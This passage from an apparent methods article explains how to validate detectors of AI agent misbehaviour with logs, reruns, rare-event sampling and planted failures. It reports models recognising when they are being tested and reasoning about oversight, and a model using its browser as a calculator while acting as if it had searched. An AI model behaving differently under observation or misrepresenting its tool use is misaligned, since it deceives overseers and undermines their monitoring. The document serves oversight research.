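A model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In records from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen 62% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.12% in real use. A detector that works on staged misbehaviour may therefore have learned to recognise when an agent has inferred it is being tested. Ordinary logs largely avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to use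 them.

### Building the test

The first step is to write down the decision the detector serves, because it determines what counts as a success. Suppose the example detector runs at every tenth step of a session, and an alarm sends the session to a reviewer, who needs two minutes to read it. The agent can take up to ten more steps in that time, so an alarm is useful only if it comes at least ten steps before the failure. The team should also fix the alarm threshold at this stage, using data that is not part of the validation.

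Next, the team builds the sampling frame, a list of every session that started during the test period, including those that crashed or lasted only a few steps. The list should come from a source the agents can't alter, such as billing records, and include each session's date, model version and customer. The team runs the detector on every session at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, using only the data available at each step. These index steps do not depend on how the session ends. A failure at step 7 counts as missed, because the detector had not yet run.

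Sampling comes after scoring. As in the earlier examples, the detector flags 10,158 sessions, and a second signal, such as customer complaints, marks 10,000 of the others. The team draws a random sample from each group and records the sampling probability:

| Group | Sessions | Read | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 10,158 | 5,079 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
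| Marked only by the second signal | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Neither | 979,842 | 5,000 | 196 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are what a team could typically expect. Reviewers read the sessions in random order, without seeing each session's detector score or group, and mark the first harmful step. The team can also mix 50 planted failures in among the sessions to test the reviewers. If they find only 40, they may also be missing real failures.

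Unclear sessions need their own label and should stay in the test data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of programs that detect malicious Android apps, counted an app as harmless if no virus scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. It left out the apps in between, about 13% of its source collection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with several of the same authors, advises against removing uncertain cases from the test data.

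With the weights applied, the detector catches an estimated 160 failures. If half of those alarms come at least ten steps before the failure, useful precision is 80 out of 10,158, or 0.8%. Reviewers would then open 127 sessions and spend about four hours for each failure they can stop in time. Among failures that either signal marked, useful recall is 80 out of 190, or 42%. By the rule of three, the third group could still contain up to about 590 failures, which would lower useful recall to 10%, so the team should publish both recall figures.

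The last step is to group the failures by incident. Suppose 60 of the 80 failures found among the flagged sessions belong to one incident, and the other 20 are unrelated. Reading half of the flagged sessions was almost certain to reveal the large incident, but had a 50% chance of revealing each of the other 20. An incident with m flagged sessions therefore gets a weight of about 1/(1 − 0.5ᵐ), and the 21 incidents found represent about 41 in the log.

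Suppose that, among the failures the detector flagged, the alarm came early enough to be useful for 36 of the 60 related ones but only 4 of the 20 unrelated ones. After weighting, the unrelated count becomes 8 of about 40. If the 30 failures the detector missed were also unrelated, its useful recall outside the large incident is 8 of 70, or 11%, compared with 42% overall.

### The same detector in a naive test

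A quicker test would take the 200 failures, assuming someone already knew them all, and match each to five harmless sessions of the same length. It would score the failures five steps before they happen and the controls at the same step. Suppose the detector flags 160 failures and 10 controls, all of them long sessions. Correcting the test one choice at a time gives very different results:

| Test | Useful alarms | Other alarms | Precision |
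|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls, scored five steps before the failure, no weights | 160 | 10 | 94% |
| Controls weighted to represent the full log | 160 | 1,109 | 12.6% |
| Every session scored at every tenth step | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| Alarms less than ten steps ahead no longer count as useful | 80 | 10,078 | 0.8% |

The naive test suggests that reviewers would find a failure in almost every flagged session they opened. The test's false-positive rate of 1% is right only because two errors cancel out. Matching on length selects sessions that cause more false alarms, and scoring each control once misses the alarms at its other steps.

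The naive test is faster, since reading its 1,200 sessions takes 40 hours instead of about 500, so a team might reasonably use it to discard weak detectors early. Scoring the surviving detector under both designs then shows how much the naive test exaggerates the detector's performance, though the amount attributed to each design choice depends on the order in which the team corrects them.

### Looking for remaining bias

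A team can check any design by training a simple baseline on only the number of steps so far, the position of the scored step and the date. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.76 and the detector 0.78, the detector has learned little about misbehaviour. It is a warning of bias if the baseline does much better on the sample than on the whole log. A high baseline score alone is not always a sign of bias, because long sessions may really be riskier.

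The baseline should also include anything that reveals where a session came from. Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with others from Google Play, recall fell from 96% to 85%, although accuracy only fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. In a separate test on code with security flaws, a simple linear classifier did better than a neural network built for the task. If an agent team takes its failures from a test environment and its controls from customers, a folder name could likewise reveal which sessions are failures.

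As another check, the team picks 200 harmless sessions, gives each an invented failure at a random step and processes them exactly like the sessions with real failures. No detector can predict these invented failures, so with 1,000 controls the AUROC should be between about 0.46 and 0.54. If the team had mistakenly scored the controls at their last step, the earlier rule that flags every session without signs of wrapping up would still have an AUROC of 0.90 on the invented failures, which would reveal the mistake.

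This check can't detect the bias that comes from scoring all real failures five steps before they happen, when the signs are strongest. Invented failures will still give an AUROC of about 0.50, because harmless sessions contain no such signs. The bias shows up only when the team scores the same detector at realistic steps.

### Later periods and later versions

Security researchers learned from malware how much a random split between training and test data can hide. Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector:

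| How they divided the apps | Linear classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly, across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

With a random split, the detector can train on one variant of a malicious program and then recognise another variant in the test, whereas in real use new families of malware keep appearing. The problem in the second row is that a detector can separate the two groups by signs of an app's age, such as which operating system functions it uses.

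Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules. All training data must be older than the test data, harmless and malicious test cases must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malicious ones. Breaking only the third rule hid the decline. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the same split by year gave scores of 0.94 and 0.96.

*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every one. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and 73% used information that would not be available in practice. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of pitfalls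 before designing an experiment.

For agents, a team should hold out a later period and a later model version separately. If version 1 continues to run after version 2 arrives, the team can test the detector on both in the same weeks. A drop in the detector's performance on version 2 alone suggests that the model is the cause, while a drop on both suggests a change in tasks or tools. One held-out week is too little because misbehaviour rates also vary while a single version is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation within one version's deployment was larger than the median change from one version to the next, though other updates during each deployment may explain part of this.

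The final check before use is a silent run of the frozen detector on live sessions. Arp and colleagues recommend real deployment, where possible, to uncover problems that a laboratory test can't reveal. The team can detect some problems before anyone has labelled a session. The example detector should flag about 10,158 of the next million sessions, so 30,000 flags would mean that the traffic or the software differs from the test. The team can also recompute each score from the stored log a week later. If the new score differs from the live one, someone probably added or changed log entries after the index step. For severe failures, another safeguard has to stay active during the run.

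### Rerunning logged conversations

A team with only five or ten failures can't learn much from any of these checks, so it may want to produce more failures. Williams and colleagues did this to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They randomly selected user messages from recent conversations, deleted everything after them and had the new model respond. Another model then labelled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases.

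When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially.

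The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the rerun and live environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

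The GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve more trust than a purely retrospective analysis, because the researchers made them before looking at the outcomes. But they had improved the method after the model's release, and they corrected two errors after learning the results. They therefore warn against treating the final comparison with older test prompts as confirmatory.

These accuracy figures also come from chat, with only one new response per conversation. An agent can fail through a long series of actions that each depend on files and websites. To rerun such sessions, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. When asked to pick the real session from a pair, a judge model picked the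 simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but a simulation that one judge model can't distinguish from a real session could still produce failures at the wrong rate.

Reruns provide failures from realistic situations for validating a detector, including failures of an unreleased model. They can't show what happens when people start using a new model for new tasks. They also can't reveal failures that the labelling model misses. Williams and colleagues used the same labelling model before and after release, so if it missed half of all cases both times, the forecast would still look accurate. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million reruns.

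### Sampling rare outputs

Rare-event sampling addresses this last problem by steering generation towards failures and then correcting for the bias this introduces. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending and is more likely to keep the change if the text becomes harder to read. It then reweights the results to recover the model's original probabilities. With about as much generated text as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could, though the most extreme estimates might still change substantially with longer runs.

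This works best if a score rises gradually as the text approaches the rare outcome, as a readability score does. Whether an agent deletes a database is a yes-or-no outcome, and Dorman and colleagues note that such outcomes need a smoother substitute score.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied harmful responses directly. They changed a model's internal activations to make it less safe, collected its responses and weighted each one by

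w = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe model).

If 200 of 1,000 responses from the unsafe model are harmful and their weights average 0.0005, the estimated probability of harm from the original model is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the unsafe model. It pauses the original model partway through many responses and groups those that seem similarly likely to end badly. It then copies responses from the groups that seem more likely to end badly and drops some from the others. Suppose 2 of 100 responses look dangerous, so that together they carry 2% of the probability. If they are replaced with 50 copies,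 each copy has a weight of 0.04%, and if 5 of the copies turn out harmful, the estimate is 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even when the grouping is poor, but a poor grouping makes it vary more.

All three methods mainly estimate risk for one fixed prompt at a time, while the example log contains a million different sessions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk across a whole log. They also found that estimates from a set of prompts could help predict the risk on unseen ones. None of the methods finds kinds of failure that the researcher hasn't defined. Detectors that use a model's activations could learn to recognise the change that made the model unsafe instead of the unsafe behaviour, so the team should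 recompute the activations by running the finished text through the original model.

### Planting failures

Planting failures in real sessions is the easiest option. If a team inserts 1,000 dangerous commands and the detector catches 800, its recall on those commands is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. This narrow margin can be misleading, because real failures may be harder to recognise, as the different miss rates of Anthropic's classifier suggested. Planted failures also provide no estimate of the detector's precision. They can't test early warning either, because the steps before a planted command come from a session that was going well.

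They are probably best used to check that the system works at all. If a detector misses a command that deletes every file in a project, the team can fix it before spending 500 hours on labelling. Rerun sessions are better for comparing model versions, and rare-event sampling is better for studying a specific prompt that already worries the team. Results from any of these methods should be reported separately from results on real failures.

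### What the report has to disclose

A team could adapt two standards from medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting how researchers developed or tested a prediction model. Test data must not share participants with the training data and should represent the people the model is meant for. For agents, a team would be wise to also keep all sessions from one incident together, in either the training or the test data. The statement also points to a separate guideline for clustered data, which suits logs with related failures.

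A complete report can still describe a bad test, so *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 questions for judging the risk of bias in a model's evaluation. The questions cover four areas, which *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes as participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. They include whether the predictors are available when the model is meant to run and whether information has leaked into the test.

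According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a high risk of bias in one area makes the overall rating high risk. The naive test would probably get that rating, since it scores sessions at a step that nobody could have identified at the time.

Many medical studies leave out the details needed for such a judgement. The review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of the tool because so many studies did not report their safeguards against leakage, their calibration or their thresholds that a full assessment would mostly have measured missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a study reports its methods.

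Neither standard was written for agents, so a team would have to add the model version, the available tools, the rule for choosing index steps, each group's sampling probability and its definition of an incident. It should also publish recall and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. A second team could then estimate the detector's precision on its own log. If its failures are half as common and the detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same there, the example detector would have a precision of about 0.8%, or 0.4% if the team needs ten steps' warning.
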